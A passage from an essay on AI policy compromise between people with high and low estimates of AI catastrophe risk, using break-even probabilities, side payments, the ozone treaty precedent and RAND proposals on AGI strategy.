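People with high estimates can complain that most of these compromises favour their opponents. If a law passes only when both sides think it worthwhile, the low-estimate party in effect has a veto, as it did over the stronger law in the earlier example. If the high-estimate party is right, disaster could still happen after a century of agreement on small measures.

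One reply is to look for precautions that are useful even if the danger is imaginary. If a measure also brings ordinary benefits B, the break-even probability falls to

p* = (C − B)/(rL).

Suppose the $100 billion precaution is a programme to secure computer networks, and it prevents $90 billion of ordinary crime. Its break-even probability falls from 1% to 0.1%, so the party whose estimate is 0.12% should now support it. Stix and Maas cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's similar point that measures against future catastrophes often have near-term benefits. But advocates can exaggerate such benefits, and some precautions have hardly any.

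The high-estimate party can also pay the other side to accept the stronger law. A party at 0.12% would lose $4 billion on balance by accepting it, while a party at 20% would gain $990 billion and could easily cover that loss. Richer members of the ozone treaty similarly paid developing countries to give up CFCs. Voters in one country can't pay each other this way, but legislators can trade concessions. For example, those who want strict audits of AI developers might accept in return a single national law that overrides state laws.

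A weak rule can lead to a stronger one if it creates inspectors, records and habits that make the next rule easier to put in place, as happened with the ozone treaty. But legislators may also conclude from passing a weak rule that they have dealt with the problem, a danger Gavin Newsom cited as a reason for vetoing California's first AI safety bill. Writing the stronger measure into the weak rule, along with the conditions that would trigger it, would partly guard against this because legislators would not have to take up the subject again before it applied.

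In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, look for a goal that both sides could share. They argue that people can enjoy the benefits of AI only if humans keep a meaningful say over their future while living alongside AI, and rival powers remain stable enough for anyone to build the institutions this requires. Yuan (2026), in a Fudan University research centre's summary of the same title for Chinese readers, highlights the argument that neither the United States nor China wants a future in which it can no longer decide its own course.

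Hardly anyone wants to lose control of the future, so the goal has wide appeal. But agreement on such an abstract goal could fail in the way Stix and Maas feared. An American official might think that keeping a say over the future requires building the most powerful AI first, while a safety researcher might think it requires that nobody build it yet. Both could endorse the two conditions and still pursue opposite policies.

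A second RAND proposal from 2026 is more specific. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep as many options open as possible. They would make the systems AI depends on more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A sceptic can support much of this as ordinary defence spending. They do not propose restricting the pace of AI progress. This makes their strategy easier for the low-estimate party to accept, but it omits what some people with high estimates want most.

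Suppose a long halt to frontier AI development would cost $1 trillion and remove 20% of the risk of the $100 trillion loss. The halt breaks even if the probability of that loss is 5%. If it has no ordinary benefits and no warning sign is likely to come in time, a party that puts the probability at 0.12% should refuse the halt, and a party that puts it at 20% should insist on it. Compensation would be difficult, because the low-estimate party would want about $976 billion to agree. Unless someone can pay that or change one side's estimate, a majority will have to either impose the halt on people who think it a terrible waste or reject it over the objections of people who think it might save their lives.
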